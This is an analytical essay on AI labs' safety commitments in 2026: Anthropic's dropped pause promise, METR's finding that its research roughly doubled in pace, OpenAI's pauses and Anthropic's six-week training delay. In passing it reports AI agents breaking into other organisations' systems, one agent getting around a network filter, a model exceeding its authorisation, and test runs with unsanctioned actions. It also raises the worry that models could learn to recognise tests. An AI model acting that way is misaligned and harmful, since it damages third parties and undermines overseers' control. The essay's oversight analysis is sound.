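Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. A researcher who joined in 2024 because the company had said it would pause can't get those two years back, and a legislator who voted against a strict law because a careful lab seemed to have committed itself can't take back that vote. Karnofsky correctly replies that the policy always permitted revision, but this doesn't fully answer the accusation, since he agrees that the policy gave the impression of a stronger commitment than its terms supported.

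Mowshowitz also thinks the new version requires outsiders to trust Anthropic almost completely. Under the policy, a developer is supposed to make a "strong argument" that it has controlled a risk, and he expects Anthropic to judge its own arguments. He adds that even people who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. The policy gives the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chances to block major advances, but Mowshowitz notices that its chart of possible situations leaves out the most likely one, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse precautions. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case.

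None of this is strong evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders fear catastrophe, because leaders who feared it and accepted Karnofsky's argument would drop the promise, and so would leaders who only wanted to protect revenue. Karnofsky suggests that a company that made such a promise for show would probably keep it until it became a burden and then abandon it. If so, dropping it early and in public is slight evidence of candour.

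The episode is better evidence about whether to rely on a sincere lab's word. Leaders whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe will break a promise if they become convinced that keeping it would make a catastrophe more likely. An indifferent company that feared a lawsuit might keep the same promise more faithfully. In Quek's terms, a commitment ties a sender's hands only if breaking it carries a significant penalty, and the visible penalty for Anthropic was mostly criticism. It had raised $30 billion earlier that month, and it completed a record stock market listing in November. People who read the 2023 policy as binding overestimated the penalty for breaking it, though they may have been right about the leaders' sincerity.

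A regulator or a contract could impose a larger penalty. Mowshowitz makes a more modest request, that Anthropic follow a clear and slower procedure before changing anything it calls a commitment. A six-month notice period, for example, would still allow revisions but would give employees and legislators time to respond before a change took effect. Karnofsky can point out that his own revision took a year, but outsiders had no way to know it was under way.

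### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's November 2026 assessment gives an unusually close view of a lab's pace. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. Midway through this period, Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that for models Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees gained access. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period, so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

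Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup fell from about 2 times to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The drop could mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
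|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence as well | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

The newest unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in its rate. Mowshowitz observes on thezvi that someone looking only at released models could draw that conclusion.

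METR's conclusion applies to tasks that a developer can specify clearly and check easily, so it may overstate the improvement in open-ended work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. METR's team was not unanimous, and none of its members tried the unreleased models. On this evidence, Anthropic has probably sped up, but the size of the change is uncertain.

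METR was confident that faster growth in computing hadn't caused the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR gave these polls little weight. An engineer who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the results, and all ten may fail. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

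In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share. thezvi quotes one extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year, but the trend covers only a few months. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat.

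Faster research isn't necessarily less careful, so these figures don't prove that Anthropic is racing. But the faster pace affects its commitments, because models reach each threshold sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for it. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's first Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. By November, METR thought this was probably happening.

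Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't present this as its official finding, read the November report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If Anthropic would also have crossed the equivalent threshold in its old policy, that policy would have required defences that Karnofsky thought the company couldn't build in time. The old promise might then have forced a pause within about eight months after Anthropic dropped it.

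The August Risk Report is also an early test of Karnofsky's hope that a company with no pause at stake would report its risks more candidly. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence wasn't false. But it made the situation sound more settled than the private version did, even though reaching a factor of two would no longer have triggered an automatic pause. Anthropic had other reasons to sound reassuring, since it was about to sell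 shares and lobby for new laws.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026 while its competitors continued. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. It stopped another training run after an agent got around a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. Within days, it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked this broader pause to earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed US government websites.

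On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are good evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety, even at a company whose leaders have given weaker evidence of fearing catastrophe than Amodei has. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the same week as OpenAI's broader pause, so OpenAI had little reason to assume its rivals would wait. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to act. An agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and possible lawsuits.

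OpenAI also went ahead when it thought its safeguards were good enough. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber danger, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's original framework had ruled out further work on any model that remained at that level after safeguards. The company limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced requests. The release therefore didn't necessarily breach that principle, but it showed how much depends on the company's judgement of its own safeguards.

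Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI's pauses are only partial evidence against this. Those whose length is known lasted weeks, and the pauses followed incidents that the company could see and describe. He was more concerned about the period when a lab can no longer show that a model is safe but has no incident to point to. A pause during that period would be harder to explain to investors, and it would be better evidence that a commitment can survive competition.

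OpenAI's pauses also bear on Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, though he declines to name them. If Anthropic's leaders believed OpenAI was one of them, they now have some reason to reconsider. They could promise to stop for as long as specified rivals also stop. Karnofsky objects to such promises because a lab can't easily tell what precautions its competitors are taking. Evaluators inside each company could supply some of that information if their job included checking its safety practices, but at OpenAI their job doesn't yet include this.

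## What Anthropic's six-week training delay shows about motive and about risk

In the late summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported that a commentator who posts as Roon welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. This was close to what Roon had asked for, since Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

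Incidents probably still influenced the delay. In September Amodei had written that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. Anthropic also had break-ins of its own, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But OpenAI paused in the summer under public scrutiny, whereas Anthropic could have started its training run in November without anyone outside noticing.

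### From a proposal to a delay

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

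He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the company would not do the rest unless the whole industry did.

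The measures Amodei announced in November go further than that. Besides delaying the training run, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse, which has delayed some launches. It also postponed full internal use of one advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

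Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety research is exempt. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows a process that could otherwise feed on itself. If a new generation takes 26 weeks to build, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%. If AI shortens the cycle to four weeks, the wait could lengthen it by as much as half. The actual effect would be smaller in both cases because the previous model can still help with research during the wait.

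### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

The actual loss is probably smaller. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that continuing smaller-scale research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all. Anthropic can presumably use the spare chips to serve customers or to refine models it has already pretrained. OpenAI had also lost several weeks that autumn, so the delay set Anthropic back less relative to OpenAI.

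A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay might be a natural gap between training runs, with Anthropic having just finished pretraining one generation and moved on to the later stages of training as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would expose it. That is a fair reason to doubt an outright lie, but Anthropic could still have honestly chosen to wait at a moment when it had little to lose by waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they have released. If so, Anthropic will have something new to sell whenever it lifts its release hold,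 even if the next training run starts late.

Anthropic's existing business hardly paused. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it offered Mythos only to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." This is consistent with what Amodei proposed, but it also means that most of the sacrifice is in products customers haven't seen yet.

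The staff transfers may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay. The latest group is only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but experienced capabilities leads are scarce, and the company will go without their work for as long as they are away. The transfers are also hard to fake, because other employees can see whether these people have really moved. Some of the benefit is commercial, though, because customers also want models that follow instructions reliably.

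The security half of Amodei's explanation is only weak evidence that the delay came from fear of catastrophe rather than ordinary prudence. A company that cared only about money would also want to protect its model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model, because they are among the most valuable things a lab owns. Such a company would find it harder to justify a delay to work on alignment, unless it expected poorly aligned models to sell badly or bring lawsuits.

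The delay is therefore moderate evidence that fear influences Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic gave up more by delaying than by endorsing a slowdown. But by Amodei's account, it had held back Mythos, a finished model with customers waiting, for about four months. The November delay is shorter and affects a model that doesn't exist yet.

On thezvi, Mowshowitz takes up a request by Scott Alexander and asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, since the answer could reveal more. A universal pause would remove Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build AI first, but he would still want the technology's benefits. If he opposed even that pause, outsiders would know that fear of his rivals was not his only reason for staying at the frontier.

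### What investors already knew

Anthropic disclosed a delay to investors before it told the public about one. In the risk factors of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, it said it had postponed pretraining of a new frontier model to strengthen its defences against the theft of model weights and other intellectual property. In the filing, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic said the delay would last "for more than a month". It warned that such measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

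Tech Trenches thinks the same fact was presented differently to two audiences. Before the listing, Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk, and afterward Amodei described it to everyone else as leadership. The newsletter has followed similar warnings since 2019 and notes that all of this year's came close to a product launch or a fundraising event, but it admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic had so many launches and financing rounds in 2026 that a warning in almost any week would have come close to one.

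The prospectus makes the delay more believable. A company that misleads investors in one can be sued, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suggested that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule and relabelled the failure as "heroic moral restraint". If so, Anthropic also misdescribed the reason to its investors. But companies have to tell prospective shareholders about important risks, so disclosing the delay wasn't a sacrifice in itself.

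The prospectus reportedly gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay, whereas Amodei also cites alignment. Anthropic may have thought investors would care mainly about theft, or its plans for the extra weeks may have grown between October and November. It would be easier to judge how much alignment contributed to the delay if the company had cited it in both places.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, gaining $14.57 to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On paper, each founder's stake of roughly 240 million shares gained about $3.5 billion. A gain is an odd result for a costly act, but the essay may have had little to do with it. MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so those funds had to buy. Tech Trenches puts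 the rise that morning at about 7% and says it can't tell how much was due to the essay.

Investors had also had five weeks to take account of the training delay. Much of what was new to them concerned policy, including a proposal for laws that might burden small competitors more than Anthropic. Some investors may have liked that, and others may have thought a careful company less likely to suffer an expensive accident. The rise in the share price doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing, since the shares might have risen further without it. But it can't be cited as evidence that Anthropic's leaders made a financial sacrifice.

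### What can change in six weeks

Anthropic's security work could reduce the risk whatever the company's motives. Someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards or use it to speed up a less careful lab's research. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain. Anthropic also trains its most sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. Karnofsky had thought defences against state-backed thieves might require a pause of years, so six weeks of work is more likely to close particular gaps than to stop the most capable attackers.

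Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment, which he said could greatly reduce the danger. The six-week delay is between 6% and 12% of that time.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying the pretraining run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can improve their methods while they wait, and the run benefits from those improvements when it begins.

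The 14-day waiting period does better in the same model. If Anthropic keeps it up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the second milestone by three and a half to five months. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects can accumulate, unlike those of a single late start. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique. Overall, he thinks Amodei has taken a step in the right direction, but not a big enough one.

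These estimates measure when dangerous abilities would arrive, not how dangerous they would be. If Anthropic starts its run in January with better security and a better understanding of how to align the model, it will have reduced the risk even if the delay postponed those abilities by only two days. Lifland's figures therefore count against treating the six weeks as a slowdown of AI, but they don't show whether Anthropic used the time well.

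### Who can check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Embedded evaluators could answer the first complaint. In September Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and METR's staff now work inside Anthropic. They could look at the original schedule, confirm when pretraining starts, and count how many people changed jobs. Nobody appears to have published such a check. Until someone does, the prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, but it can't show whether the delay improved anything.

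The 14-day rule is harder to monitor than a start date. A better way to make models follow instructions could count as safety research and also make later models more useful for building their successors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety research, but he doesn't say that anyone will check what Anthropic does during the 14 days or publish a record of it. The newsletter compares the rule to the written instructions for its own coding agents, one of which twice ignored an instruction in capital letters.

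Anthropic will have to decide whether it is ready to start training while it pays for computing and its rivals release new models. It now assesses the risks before each more powerful training run, but its own Responsible Scaling Officer approves the assessments. The company could make the January decision easier to trust by hiring an outside team to try to steal dummy weights before and after the security work, and by promising not to start training until the second attempt fails.

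Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the laws that Amodei proposes. On thezvi he strongly supports independent audits of risk reports, but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. He doesn't know how to write a reporting requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and thinks Anthropic could game one too if it chose. He has similar doubts about compulsory testing, and wants Anthropic to explain how the tests could have "teeth". He thinks the promise of embedded evaluators is excellent, but says it hasn't fully held up in practice, because labs have trade secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying.

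A regulator that could block training runs would provide some enforcement. Amodei had already called for the government to have the power to block releases, and he now wants that power to cover internal training too. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much narrower. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The November proposal is therefore clearly better for anyone who wants outside control, but Amodei cited no bill text or sponsor for its most novel part, the speed limit.

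Outside control has dangers of its own. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that large labs would end up writing the rules. To address part of this, Amodei proposes letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm even when they have obeyed the federal rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both proposals.

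### What rivals did

The race continued while Anthropic prepared to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and on 29 November Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. But the companies had been developing these models long before they could have known about the delay, so the releases can't show whether Anthropic's restraint influenced them. Their decisions in early 2027 will be more informative, especially if one of them shortens its testing or brings forward a training run.

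A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that these limits would evolve over time. The two men wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

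Amodei's speed limit would impose a waiting period that slows each step but lets capabilities keep rising. Altman and Brockman instead propose a cap, which would stop capabilities at some level until people agreed to raise it. In principle, a cap offers more protection if alignment takes many years to solve. But Altman and Brockman gave no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so outsiders can't yet tell what OpenAI would have to give up, or when. They probably drafted their essay before reading Amodei's, so it is poor evidence that his example influenced them.

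### Evidence that doesn't depend on motive

Some evidence would bear on the risk even if Anthropic had postponed the training run purely to protect its profits. The UK's AI Security Institute carried out 122 test runs in late July that could serve as a baseline. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, according to Freedom Bunker. If the institute repeated the tests on the next model, a large fall in unsanctioned actions would be some evidence of better alignment, provided that the model hadn't merely learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic would have to allow this, and it recently refused to let a British agency test its latest model.

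| Evidence | How it would bear on risk | Whether this case supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before and after the delay | They could show whether security or alignment improved | Not yet. METR has people in place who could run or observe such tests |
| Audited risk assessments | An auditor could find errors that Anthropic missed or preferred not to see | Partly. Anthropic assesses each more powerful run, but its own officer approves the result |
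| Incident rates | Fewer break-ins or unsanctioned actions under similar conditions would suggest safer models | Not yet. The July tests offer a baseline, but the next model doesn't exist |
| Rivals' responses | Matching delays would multiply the benefit, and faster work elsewhere could cancel it | Not yet. OpenAI has made a proposal, and Google's recent releases came before the announcement |
| Power outside the lab to stop a training run | Someone without a stake in the model could overrule a mistaken or self-serving decision | No. Amodei has asked Congress for such a power, but Anthropic alone decides when this run begins |
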